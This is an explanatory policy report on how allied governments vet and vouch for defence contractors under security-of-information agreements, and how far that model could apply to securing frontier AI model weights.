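# Allied security agreements and contractor clearances as a model for AI developers

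## What problem do clearances between allies solve, and why ask about AI developers?

Allied governments regularly let companies in each other's countries hold secret military information. They do so under security-of-information agreements, which are treaties or less formal arrangements in which states promise to protect the classified information they share. Each government vets the companies on its own territory, grants a clearance to those that pass, and answers to its partners for how those companies guard the material. NATO and the European Union each have a common set of rules for this, and many pairs of states have their own agreements.

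Suppose the Norwegian navy wants a German shipyard to repair the sonar on its submarines. (The two countries are in fact buying submarines of a common design from a German builder.) The engineers need drawings that show what the sonar can detect and at what range, which would help an enemy evade it. If the yard were in Norway, the Norwegian government would check the engineers' backgrounds, find out who owns the yard, and inspect the locks and computer network before releasing the drawings. It can do very little of this in Germany, because German citizens have no duty to answer Norwegian investigators and Norwegian officials may not search a private building in another country. Norway would also have little recourse after a leak, which would be a matter for German police and courts. It could take the yard's word that the drawings will be safe, but the yard has an incentive to say so because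 it wants the contract.

So the German government does the checking. Norwegian officials ask their German counterparts whether the yard holds a clearance high enough for the drawings. If it does, the Germans confirm this in a written clearance assurance. If not, they can vet the yard and its staff under German law, with German investigators, and confirm the result later. The drawings travel only after Germany has given this assurance, through channels that both governments have approved. Germany monitors the yard throughout the work, and if drawings go missing it investigates and tells Norway. Norway relies on a judgement that it did not make and cannot easily test. In return, it can use a shipyard that would otherwise have been closed to it, and Germany benefits in the same way when a Norwegian company works on German equipment.

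### Basic terms

Governments classify information to protect it when its disclosure would do harm, and they set the level according to how much harm officials expect. NATO has four levels: COSMIC TOP SECRET for information whose disclosure would do the alliance exceptionally grave damage, NATO SECRET for grave damage, NATO CONFIDENTIAL for damage, and NATO RESTRICTED for information whose disclosure would be detrimental to the alliance's interests or effectiveness. National scales do not all match. The United States, for instance, has three levels and no "restricted", so states that exchange secrets must agree which of their markings are equivalent.

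To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance at its level or higher and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. An engineer who repairs sonars and holds a SECRET clearance is therefore not entitled to see the SECRET plans of the torpedo tubes.

Originator control is the rule that whoever created classified information decides who else may receive it. Even if the German government has the sonar drawings in its files, it cannot show them to France or to a second German company unless Norway agrees.

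Each state has a national security authority, the government body that answers to other states for protecting their classified material. It is unrelated to the US National Security Agency, which is an intelligence service. A designated security authority applies the national security authority's rules to industry. In Germany the interior ministry is the national security authority and the economics ministry is the designated security authority, while in some other states one body does both jobs.

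Clearances come in two kinds. A facility security clearance is a government's formal finding that a company site can be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. A personnel security clearance is the equivalent finding about a person. The sonar repair needs both, because classified information could leak through a poorly guarded building or an untrustworthy engineer.

An attestation is a statement that a company or a government meets its security requirements, which the recipient accepts without checking for itself. In an inspection, someone visits and checks whether the requirements are met. Clearances between allies combine the two. German officials inspect the yard, and Norway receives an attestation. The value of that attestation depends on how thorough the German inspection was and on whether anyone checks the German authorities.

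### Why the theft of an AI model is other countries' business

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

A model's weights cost far more to produce than to misuse. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, and may be able to infer the architecture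 from the weights themselves. The files are terabytes in size, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. The developer's safeguards, such as monitoring customers and closing the accounts of those who misuse the model, do not apply to a private copy.

That copy can run anywhere and harm people outside the country where it was stolen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists lower barriers to developing weapons of mass destruction among the global risks of advanced AI. If a stolen model gave that kind of help, the Japanese or French government would have as much to fear as the US government, but no say in how a company in California guards its servers. Allies also have a strategic reason to worry about theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic,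 wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A successful theft could erase a lead of that size at once and undo any plans an allied state had based on it.

The public record does not establish how likely such a theft is. In 2024, RAND counted at least one and perhaps two irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral. But many of the national security experts RAND consulted reported that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the small number of known leaks is weak evidence of safety.

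The evidence of motive is better. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cyber security agency CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American frontier models. Distillation means collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them. A better-guarded data centre would do little to prevent it. It requires no access to the weights, so the warning does not prove that anyone has stolen them, but it does indicate how valuable a copy would be to a competitor. Developers also act as if the danger were real. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

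A developer has more than weights worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. This know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. Weights are more like the sonar drawings because they form a single digital object with a known location. That makes it possible to count the copies, list the people with access and inspect the room, which is what a facility clearance is for.

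### The five security levels

A state that wanted to know how well a foreign developer guards its weights would need a way to describe that security. The most widely used vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each. From this it defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand.

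- SL1 stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever opportunity comes up.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that they can carry out more than 100 times a year.
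- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

For each level, RAND added a list of measures that includes everything on the lists for lower levels. Some of the measures come directly from defence contracting. At SL3, a developer follows the standard that American defence contractors use for sensitive but unclassified information. At SL5, it gives the weights protection equivalent to what the US government requires for the most closely held Top Secret material.

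RAND described the scale's lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. So when a developer reports that it has reached SL4, a foreign government still has to ask who made that judgement and what they looked at.

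RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies, has since begun to work out what SL5 would involve. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion, and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Estimates of companies' current levels are largely guesswork. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but noted that none of this is stated publicly.

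### Who vouches for an AI developer?

For the most part, developers vouch for their own security, as if the shipyard itself were assuring Norway that the drawings would be safe. They publish safety frameworks describing the security they intend to have, and some use RAND's terms. Google DeepMind's framework recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model could do, but AI Lab Watch, a critical blog, found nothing in it that would hold the company to the recommendation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the industry's frameworks, which sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

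Even the most ambitious plans do not have a government vouch for a company's staff and sites. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the secure site, and five tiers of company vetting replace government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call these tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance programme, but leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against a determined state. The US government has begun to offer some help. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a 2026 presidential memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists personnel vetting among the kinds of assistance they may give.

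A government could go further and inspect. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They set out options for AI ranging from self-regulation by companies to a regime in which a new federal body conducts audits and in-person inspections and government testers try to break in. They judged that this strictest option would give the most security and put the heaviest burden on industry. All of these options are ways for Washington to assure itself that American companies are secure. Under a clearance between allies, the inspecting government also passes its finding to another state, which relies on it.

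Most writing on how states could check each other's AI work starts from distrust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the United States and China as its model case, allows for a state that spends billions of dollars on cheating, and looks for tools that would detect the violation. Allied clearances instead assume that the other government is honest and competent in overseeing the companies on its own soil. This makes them far cheaper to run, but vulnerable where the assumption is wrong. RAND's analysis mostly concerned thieves from abroad, but it warned that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A foreign state has little reason to rely on a government's assurance if it suspects that government of wanting the weights for itself.

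Whatever method is used, the two cases also differ in where the protected information comes from. Clearances protect a secret that one state gives to another, and that the second state passes on to a company. The US rule for contractors, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), is slightly wider because it covers classified information "disclosed to or developed by" them, but that information is still a government's secret, and the company has agreed to guard it. Model weights begin as the property of the developer, which trains them for its own purposes, and no state, foreign or domestic, has entrusted it with a secret.

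## What do states promise in an agreement to protect each other's secrets?

Allied states make their basic promises about each other's secrets in short treaties. NATO's Agreement for the Security of Information, which the Dutch government printed as *Verdrag tussen de Partijen bij het Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag* (1997), has nine articles and three annexes. An agreement that Canada and Ukraine brought into force in April 2026 makes similar promises but is longer, because it also covers companies, visits and leaks. Under either agreement, a state has little recourse if its partner breaks a promise.

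### The NATO agreement, article by article

Article 1 contains four promises. Members must protect classified information that NATO produces, that a member submits to NATO, or that one member gives another for a NATO programme, project or contract. They must maintain the information's classification and make every effort to guard it accordingly, so Germany cannot treat a Norwegian SECRET document as if it were only RESTRICTED. They may use the information only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty and of decisions under it. And they may not disclose it to anyone outside NATO without the originator's consent.

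The agreement does not cover a member's national purchases. If Norway orders a sonar repair for its own navy, the drawings it sends to a German yard fall outside the agreement because the repair is not a NATO project. Norway and Germany would need a separate agreement, which Article 5 lets members make about their own information. Article 1 is also weaker than the general rule of originator control, because it restricts only disclosure outside NATO. On its wording alone, Germany could pass a document from a NATO project to France. The rules of a particular project can be stricter. The industrial part of NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1974) allowed a project's charter to forbid release even to other NATO members unless all the participating states agreed.

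Article 2 requires each member to have a national security authority, and requires the members to set standards that ensure "a common degree of protection". Under Article 3, each member must clear its own nationals before they take up official duties that could give them access to information marked CONFIDENTIAL or above. The vetting must determine whether someone is loyal and trustworthy enough to have access without posing an unacceptable risk, and members must help each other with it on request. For example, if a German official had lived in Italy for ten years, the German authorities could ask the Italian ones to help check those years.

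Under Article 4, the Secretary General ensures that NATO's own bodies follow the agreement. Under Articles 6 to 8, a state joins by ratifying or acceding under its own constitution and depositing the document with the US government, and the agreement takes effect for it thirty days later. Joining NATO does not by itself bring a state under the agreement. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024 but came under the agreement only on 2 August, according to Utrikesdepartementet's *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024), the Swedish foreign ministry's edition of the text.

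Article 9 lets any member leave on one year's notice. A member that leaves is still bound by the obligations it has already taken on, so it must keep protecting the secrets it holds. Otherwise, a government could withdraw from the agreement and then sell or publish them.

No article of the treaty covers inspecting another member's security, reporting a leak, sharing costs, settling disputes or punishing a breach. NATO keeps its detailed procedures in a separate set of security rules that predates the treaty.

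### From the rules of 1950 to those of 2020

NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, a history from the alliance's archives, begins with a security agreement that the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approved in January 1950. The chiefs of staff of every member except Iceland, which had none, signed it. The signatories agreed to keep each other's classifications and to disclose nothing to other nations without the originator's consent. They also promised to prevent the loss of patent rights and not to use the information to manufacture anything for non-military purposes, so governments were evidently worried about commercial rivals as well as spies.

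NATO issued revised rules in April 1952 and again in March 1955. When the Council adopted the 1955 version, it recorded that one paragraph did not give NATO's Security Bureau, a forerunner of the NATO Office of Security, any "executive or other authority within national systems". Members wanted common rules but did not want NATO staff to enforce them inside their countries.

The Council added rules for industry in 1958. By 1974, NATO's text required each member to have the means to make its security requirements binding on companies, and the right to inspect what companies did to meet them. The NATO Office of Security could examine a company's site only if the national authorities agreed. The 1997 agreement superseded the versions of the basic promises that the Council had approved in 1952 and 1955, and put those promises in a ratified treaty. The procedures remain in documents that the Council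 can change without asking every parliament to ratify them again. NATO replaced the 1955 rules with a new security policy in 2002 and revised that policy in 2020.

### What Canada and Ukraine agreed

Ukraine is outside NATO, so Canada needed a separate agreement with it. They signed it in Brussels on 3 December 2024, and it took effect on 7 April 2026. The *Agreement Between Canada and Ukraine on the Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (Canada Treaty Series, 2026) covers information that passes between the governments, from a government to a company in the other country, or between companies. Each state names a security authority to run the agreement. Canada chose a directorate of its procurement department, and Ukraine chose its domestic intelligence agency, the Security Service of Ukraine.

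The agreement includes a table of equivalent markings, which do not follow their literal translations. Ukraine's *taiemno* literally means "secret" but corresponds to Canada's CONFIDENTIAL. Canada's SECRET corresponds to *tsilkom taiemno*, "completely secret", and TOP SECRET to a marking that means "of special importance". A clerk in Kyiv who translated SECRET word for word would therefore file a Canadian document one level too low. Canada also has three PROTECTED markings for sensitive information that is not formally classified. Ukraine protects this information under its own markings, with PROTECTED C at the same level as SECRET.

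A state that receives information may use it only for the purpose for which the other state provided it, and must obey any further limits the originator sets in writing. It may not lower or remove the marking without written consent. It also needs consent to copy or translate material classified CONFIDENTIAL or above.

Suppose Canada's defence department wants a Ukrainian company to build a drone around a Canadian radio whose design is SECRET. Canada may not award the contract or release the design until Ukraine's Security Service confirms that the company meets the security requirements. The Security Service must respond to a request for a clearance assurance within eight working days, unless the two states agree otherwise. If the company has no clearance, or too low a clearance, the Security Service must assess it at Canada's request. The Security Service can later suspend or withdraw any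 clearance it grants, but must promptly tell Canada if it does.

Ukraine must also ensure that the company's site meets its security requirements, that everyone with access has a clearance and a need-to-know, and that someone inspects the site periodically. The company needs its own cleared security officer. Ukraine would require much the same of a company that held Ukrainian secrets.

Ukraine may not pass the radio's design to a third party without Canada's written consent. But under the agreement, a company with a facility security clearance from either state does not count as a third party. Ukraine would need consent to involve a Polish manufacturer, but apparently not to involve a second cleared Ukrainian company in building the same drone, unless Canada had ruled this out in advance. By accepting Ukrainian clearances, Canada therefore lets Ukraine decide which Ukrainian companies to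 trust.

A Canadian engineer who needs to see the classified production line must apply through Canada's security authority, which normally sends the request to Ukraine at least thirty working days before the visit. The request includes the engineer's passport or identity card number, clearance level and reason for visiting. Ukraine approves it if Canada has authorised the visit and the engineer has a suitable clearance and a need-to-know. For a long contract, the two authorities can approve a series of visits together. These rules cover visits for work on the drone. A different article covers visits to check how well the other state protects secrets, which take place only if both states agree.

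### What an industrial security annex adds

The drone company has not signed the treaty, so it has no direct obligations under it. An industrial security annex therefore requires governments to put security terms into the company's contract.

States often keep these industrial rules in a companion document. The *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990) between the US Department of Defense and the Dutch Ministry of Defence, for instance, implements a general agreement from 1960 and replaced industrial procedures from 1982. A guide by the Department of the Army (2014) treats the industrial agreement attached to a general agreement as the overarching authority for protecting classified information in dealings with foreign governments. When American officials need to explain its requirements to contractors, they must use security clauses in the contract rather than the standard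 form for classified work by US companies.

Canada and Ukraine wrote the rules for contractors into the treaty itself. Every classified contract must describe the secret information that the company will receive or produce, and give the classification level of each part. It must also include clauses on who may see the information, how to send it, how to return or destroy it, and how to report a possible leak. The company may use the information only for that contract. The contract must also say how the company's own government can inspect its site. For a large or complex project, the two security authorities write joint security instructions and attach them to the contract.

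The Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, which brings together the authorities responsible for industrial security in different countries, provides common templates and procedures that governments can use instead of drafting such clauses afresh with every partner. Its members include every NATO country except Iceland, as well as Australia, Austria, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International bilateral security instruments* presents bilateral agreements largely as a way to help Canadian suppliers bid for contracts abroad. A government therefore has a commercial reason to be a reliable partner, because its companies lose work if other states stop accepting its assurances.

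### The American conditions on arms sales

The United States also puts security promises into the sale of individual weapons. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a textbook chapter from the Pentagon's university for officials who work on arms sales, describes three conditions that come from the Arms Export Control Act:

- The buyer may not transfer the weapon or its technical data to anyone except its own officers, employees and agents without US consent.
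- The buyer may not use them for anything but the agreed purpose without US consent.
- The buyer must give them substantially the same degree of security as the US government does.

These conditions are standard terms in every Letter of Offer and Acceptance, the document by which the US government sells arms to another government. A buyer accepts them by signing the letter, even if it is not one of the about 72 countries that have a general security-of-information agreement with the United States. The two defence ministries can also add an agreement that covers only the sale of a particular system. DSCA's *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement*, a model from the Pentagon agency that runs arms sales, gives this agreement precedence over the sales letter if the two seem to conflict.

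The conditions apply to weapons and technical data that the United States controls, and much military hardware is unclassified. A government can therefore demand protection for something it has never classified, if the buyer wants the item enough to accept the terms.

### Who decides, who investigates and who pays

Before a state shares a secret with another state, it decides whether the recipient will protect it well enough. The agreement between Canada and Ukraine expressly leaves both sides free to share nothing, and the NATO agreement does not require members to share any particular secret. American officials decide case by case. According to DSCU, they may release classified military information only if the recipient will give it substantially the same protection as the United States does. They treat the negotiation of a general security agreement as partial evidence that the recipient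 intends to provide that protection. American teams also visit foreign governments and their defence industries to assess how well they would protect the information.

An American transfer of classified material is complete only when the recipient government's representative confirms that the government has final custody of the material and full control of safeguarding it. From then on, the recipient's officials decide day to day whether a lock, a computer network or an employee is good enough.

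The texts set different standards for those judgements. Canada and Ukraine each promise to protect the other's information at least as well as their own information at the equivalent level. If Ukraine guarded its own secrets badly, it could guard Canada's just as badly without breaking this promise, though it might still break a separate promise to use "every available means" to prevent a loss. The American condition compares the buyer's protection with that of the United States. This gives the United States firmer grounds for complaint, but the buyer must match a system that it did not design and may not fully know. NATO members write their standards together, which avoids both problems but requires all of them to agree.

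The recipient also investigates leaks. If the drone company thinks it may have lost the radio's design, it tells the Security Service. Ukraine must then immediately inform Canada and open an investigation, without waiting for proof of a loss. It must later report the result and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat.

This gives the Security Service a conflict of interest, because it would be investigating a company it had cleared. If it found that the company was careless, people might ask why nobody had noticed. Canada could open its own investigation, and Ukraine would have to assist if asked. But Canadian officers would have no more power to search a Ukrainian factory than Norwegian officers have to search a German shipyard. They would depend on what Ukraine chose to show them.

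Each state pays its own costs of carrying out the agreement. Ukraine pays to vet and inspect the companies that hold Canadian secrets, and Canada does the same for companies that hold Ukrainian secrets. No clause covers the cost of damage from a leak. If a leak forced Canada to redesign the radio, it could ask Ukraine for compensation, but the agreement contains no promise to pay.

The table lists steps that Canada might want Ukraine to take after a leak at the drone company, grouped by whether Ukraine has already promised them.

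| Ukraine has promised to | Canada can only ask Ukraine to |
|---|---|
| report a possible loss immediately | let Canadian officials check security at the site |
| investigate and share the result | let Canadian officers run the investigation |
| explain how it will prevent another loss | adopt stricter security requirements |
| assist a Canadian investigation | withdraw the company's clearance or prosecute its staff |
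| return or destroy the material if Canada requests it | pay for the damage |

Most of the promises concern information about the leak, while changes to how Ukraine runs its own system need new consent. The agreement names no court or arbitrator to enforce even the promises. If Canada believed that Ukraine had covered up a leak, the agreement would provide only for consultations between the two governments.

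### Is the main sanction to stop sharing?

If an injured state cannot inspect, sue or collect damages under the agreement, its main sanction seems to be to stop sharing, and the legal texts mostly support this view. Canada has no duty to give Ukraine anything, so it could stop the same day, without notice or proof of a breach. Formal termination would take three months and add little, because both states would still have to protect what they already held. General international law entitles a state to reparation when another breaks a treaty, but a government that sought it over a leak would have to reveal a good deal about the secret and how it got out.

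A state can also reduce its sharing without ending it. American disclosure policy has a classified annex that sets, for each country and each category of military information, the highest classification level that officials may release. DSCU notes that a survey of a country's security can lead to changes in that annex. The United States could then stop sending a country SECRET information about missiles but continue to send less sensitive material. Any government can also refuse contracts to a single careless company.

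The worst outcome for that company would probably be for its own government to withdraw its facility security clearance. It would then lose access to classified work for its own armed forces and for every foreign customer that requires a clearance. The main sanction between states is therefore to stop sharing secrets, but the people who let a leak happen have more to fear from officials in their own country. The state whose secrets leaked cannot control whether those officials act.

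Another weakness of the sanction is that the injured state often relies on the recipient to report the leak. If Canada cut Ukraine off after every report, Ukrainian officials would have a reason to delay the next one or to decide that the loss was too uncertain to mention. Canada would do better to react mildly to a leak that Ukraine reported promptly and harshly to one that it had hidden. The agreement leaves this choice to Canada and doesn't distinguish between the two cases, except that hiding a leak would itself break the duty to report.

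Stopping the sharing of secrets also does nothing about those that have already leaked, and it can hurt the owner. If Norway withheld the remaining drawings halfway through the sonar repair, it would have a submarine it could not use. The threat to stop sharing works best when the recipient expects to need many more secrets and the owner can manage without the recipient's help.

Frontier AI developers are not entrusted with their model weights by any state, so a foreign government worried about a developer's security would usually lack this sanction. Japan, for example, would have to withhold something else that the company or the US government wanted, such as access to Japanese customers or supplies for data centres. Threatening to do so might be powerful, but a security-of-information agreement would not provide that threat.

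## How does a company get a facility clearance that another country will accept?

States accept each other's facility security clearances because each government has promised to carry out minimum checks before granting one. NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) sets out the checks for NATO work and binds every member. DKSI, Bulgaria's security authority, still lists the 2015 edition among NATO's rules.

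### What the government checks

A clearance covers a particular site, which can be a factory, an office, a laboratory or even a university. Companies need one for NATO work at CONFIDENTIAL or above. Before granting it, the national or designated security authority must assess:

- the integrity of the company
- the personnel security clearances of owners, directors, managers and staff who need access to the secrets or will supervise the work
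- foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning ties that could let a foreign interest direct the company or reach its secrets
- the company's protective measures, such as its locks, its handling of documents and the security of its computers

The directive leaves much of the judgement to national authorities. They must deal adequately with foreign ties, for example, but the directive sets no percentage of foreign ownership at which a company fails. National law also decides whether owners and board members must be vetted. Poland could therefore refuse a company that Italy would clear, even if both followed the rules.

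After the government clears a company, the company may move to a new building, replace its chief executive or gain a new majority shareholder. NATO requires each authority to have a way of learning about such changes, and keeping the authority informed is largely the job of the facility security officer. Every cleared site must have one. The officer must be a cleared employee and a citizen of the host country or another NATO state, and must either be a member of management or report directly to one.

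The security officer trains staff, makes spot checks and opens the first inquiry into any breach. The officer also tells the authority about changes in ownership or management, suspected spying and possible losses, and the authority then decides whether the clearance can stand. This is awkward for the officer, who has to report the failings of the company that pays his or her salary. The authority can also inspect the site itself and approve or reject the security measures there, so it does not have to rely on the officer's reports alone.

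### Why a company cannot simply apply

Governments generally clear a company only when someone has classified work for it, because vetting takes officials' time and a company without such work has no need to know classified information. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) rules out "speculative clearances". If a British company needs clearance for a foreign contract, the foreign contracting authority must request it, as the company cannot request its own. The United States also requires a sponsor.

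This could shut out newcomers, who would need a contract to get a clearance and a clearance to get a contract. NATO avoids this by letting a company bid without a facility clearance if it can prepare the bid without holding secrets at its own site. If its bid is chosen, the contracting authority asks the company's government to clear it and waits for the result before awarding the contract. In exceptional cases the company may start on the RESTRICTED parts of the work in the meantime, but the contract must end if the government refuses the clearance.

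Some bids require the company to keep secret documents on its premises. Only companies with a clearance can submit these bids, which gives established contractors an advantage.

### An American company hires a German one

Suppose an American company is building a missile for the US Navy and wants a German company to make the cooling unit for the missile's heat sensor. The design of the unit is SECRET. The missile is an American programme, so NATO's directive does not govern the work directly, but the two governments can use much the same steps and form.

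The American company first needs an export authorisation from its own government. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), requires this before the two companies negotiate or sign a subcontract. DCSA clears and oversees contractors for the Pentagon. The authorisation settles whether Germany may have the design, but not whether the German company can guard it.

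To check a German site's clearance, the American company's security officer fills in a Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet with the site's name and address, its security contact, the level of clearance it needs, and the contract and programme that make the request necessary. The officer sends the sheet to DCSA, which puts the request to the German economics ministry, Germany's designated security authority.

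DCSA accepts confirmation only through government channels, so the German company cannot shorten this step by showing the Americans a certificate. British authorities take the same view and do not issue clearance certificates to companies. A certificate would still look valid after the government had withdrawn the clearance.

NATO's version of the sheet has boxes that let the requesting government ask whether a site holds a clearance at a given level, whether it can protect classified material kept there, and whether its computers may process such material. The requesting government can also ask the other government to start the clearance process if the site does not meet the requirements.

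The reply is also a set of boxes. The ministry states whether the company has a clearance and at what level, or whether the process is under way. It gives the highest level of documents that the site can protect and the highest level that its computers can handle. It can add an expiry date and remarks. NATO members should make every effort to reply within five working days, or three if the case is urgent. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on Industrial Security* (2016) allow ten. These times are for answering the form, and vetting a company from the beginning can take much longer.

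Suppose the ministry replies that the company has a SECRET clearance and can store SECRET documents, but its computers are approved only up to CONFIDENTIAL. The German engineers could read the design on paper but not load it into their design software. The Americans ask for an upgrade. The company installs a separate network, German officials approve it, and the ministry sends a new reply.

The companies can now sign the subcontract. It includes a security aspects letter, which lists the information the German company must protect and at what level. Here the letter might classify the unit's operating temperature as SECRET, because an enemy could use it to work out what the sensor can detect, but leave the outer dimensions unclassified. NATO's standard letter also requires a company to copy as little as possible, keep a record of its cleared employees, and obtain approval before it brings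 in its own subcontractor. A company that ignores the letter may lose the contract without reimbursement.

Under NATO's procedure, the contracting side's authority sends a copy of these terms to the authority that oversees the contractor. This matters because German inspectors cannot easily check whether the company is protecting the operating temperature if nobody has told them it is secret.

The drawings leave the United States only after that. American officials hand them to German officials, who pass them to the company's cleared engineers, unless the two governments have approved another route, such as a cleared courier.

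The American company must ask DCSA to verify the German clearance again every year. Suppose that in the second year an investor from outside NATO offers to buy a controlling share of the German company. The security officer reports the offer to the ministry, which decides whether the sale would threaten the secrets. It could allow the sale on condition that the investor has no access to the missile work, or it could withdraw the clearance.

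If the ministry withdraws the clearance, it must notify the American authorities. NATO's directive requires an authority to notify "at once" every other authority to which it has confirmed the clearance, and the sheet includes a promise to report changes. The American company then stops sending secrets and ends the subcontract under a clause written for this purpose. The German company must return the drawings, or destroy them if the Americans agree.

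The yearly check is useful mainly if this notice fails to arrive. A ministry might lose track of which governments it had told about a clearance, especially years later. Some NATO states put no expiry date on their clearances, so without the yearly check an old reply could remain in an American file indefinitely.

### What the form leaves out

The Americans learn from the reply that the German company passed and what it may hold. The reply has no field for the company's owners, any foreign ties the ministry found, the conditions it imposed because of those ties, the date and result of the last inspection, or earlier leaks. The ministry could put any of this under "remarks", but the instructions do not require it to.

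The replies can therefore be identical for a company that passed easily and one that barely passed. If the Americans were choosing between two German suppliers, the sheets would not help them choose the safer one.

The form is short for good reasons. Its contents are normally unclassified, so officials can send it electronically and answer within days. A list of a company's weak points would be valuable to a spy and would need much more protection. The Americans would also lose most of the benefit of the arrangement if they had to repeat the German assessment for every subcontract.

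The omission of ownership is harder to defend, because the two governments may judge the same owner differently. In a FOCI assessment, "foreign" means foreign to the government granting the clearance, so Germany would not count a German shareholder as a foreign tie, although to the United States that shareholder is as foreign as the company. More seriously, Germany might consider a third-country investor harmless while the United States suspects that investor of working for a rival's intelligence service. American officials could often find the investor's name in a company register, but they would not learn from the sheet what the German ministry knew about the investor or why it was satisfied.

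### How the United States clears its own companies

If a German company wanted an American subcontractor, the inquiry would go to the American authorities, who would vet the subcontractor. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Defense's operating manual for contractors. The same rules cover secrets that companies receive from foreign governments and from the US government. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence share responsibility for the system.

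A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor the newcomer. According to *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024), DCSA received nearly 2,300 sponsorships a year and rejected half of them. It also rejected more than 70% of the document packages companies submitted, but still issued about 1,200 clearances a year. That is close to the number of sponsorships it accepted, so most companies whose sponsorships were accepted probably corrected their documents and passed. The hard part seems to be showing that the work requires a clearance.

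The company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats need personnel clearances. Other directors often don't need one if the board formally excludes them from classified information.

The company must also declare its foreign ties, including significant foreign shareholders, debts to foreign lenders and income from foreign customers. If these could give a foreign interest influence over classified work, the company and the government agree on a way to limit that influence. The same issue would arise for an AI company with foreign investors. The table shows the main methods, using the invented case of a French group that buys a stake in an American drone maker.

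| The French group | Usual method | What changes at the American company |
|---|---|---|
| owns some shares but cannot choose a director | board resolution | The board acknowledges the French holding and certifies each year that the group has no access to classified information. |
| can choose a director but does not control the company | security control agreement | Independent directors with US clearances join the board and oversee security. |
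| controls the company and keeps a voice in running it | special security agreement | Cleared independent directors outnumber the group's own. The company may need special approval for the most sensitive secrets, such as those at Top Secret. |
| controls the company but gives up its voice | proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens exercise the group's voting rights and run the company independently. |

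The French group gives up little under the first two methods. If it buys the whole company, it has a harder choice. Under a special security agreement, it can still take part in business decisions, but the company may find it harder to win the most sensitive contracts. Under a proxy agreement, the company can compete for those contracts, but the group keeps little more than the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as selling or merging the company. A voting trust has much the same effect, except that the group also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British arms company, works under a special security agreement.

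All these methods rely on people at the company to keep the owner out. An independent director can vote against a French owner's request for drone designs, but may never learn that an engineer emailed them to Paris as a favour. Companies under the stronger agreements therefore also have plans to monitor electronic communications with the owner and control access to technology.

After granting a clearance, the agency reviews the site at intervals it sets according to the risk. It rates the company's security on a five-step scale from "superior" to "unsatisfactory". An American information sheet sent to a German official would not include this rating, or show whether the company had no foreign owner or had one under a proxy agreement.

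### What governments have standardised and where they still differ

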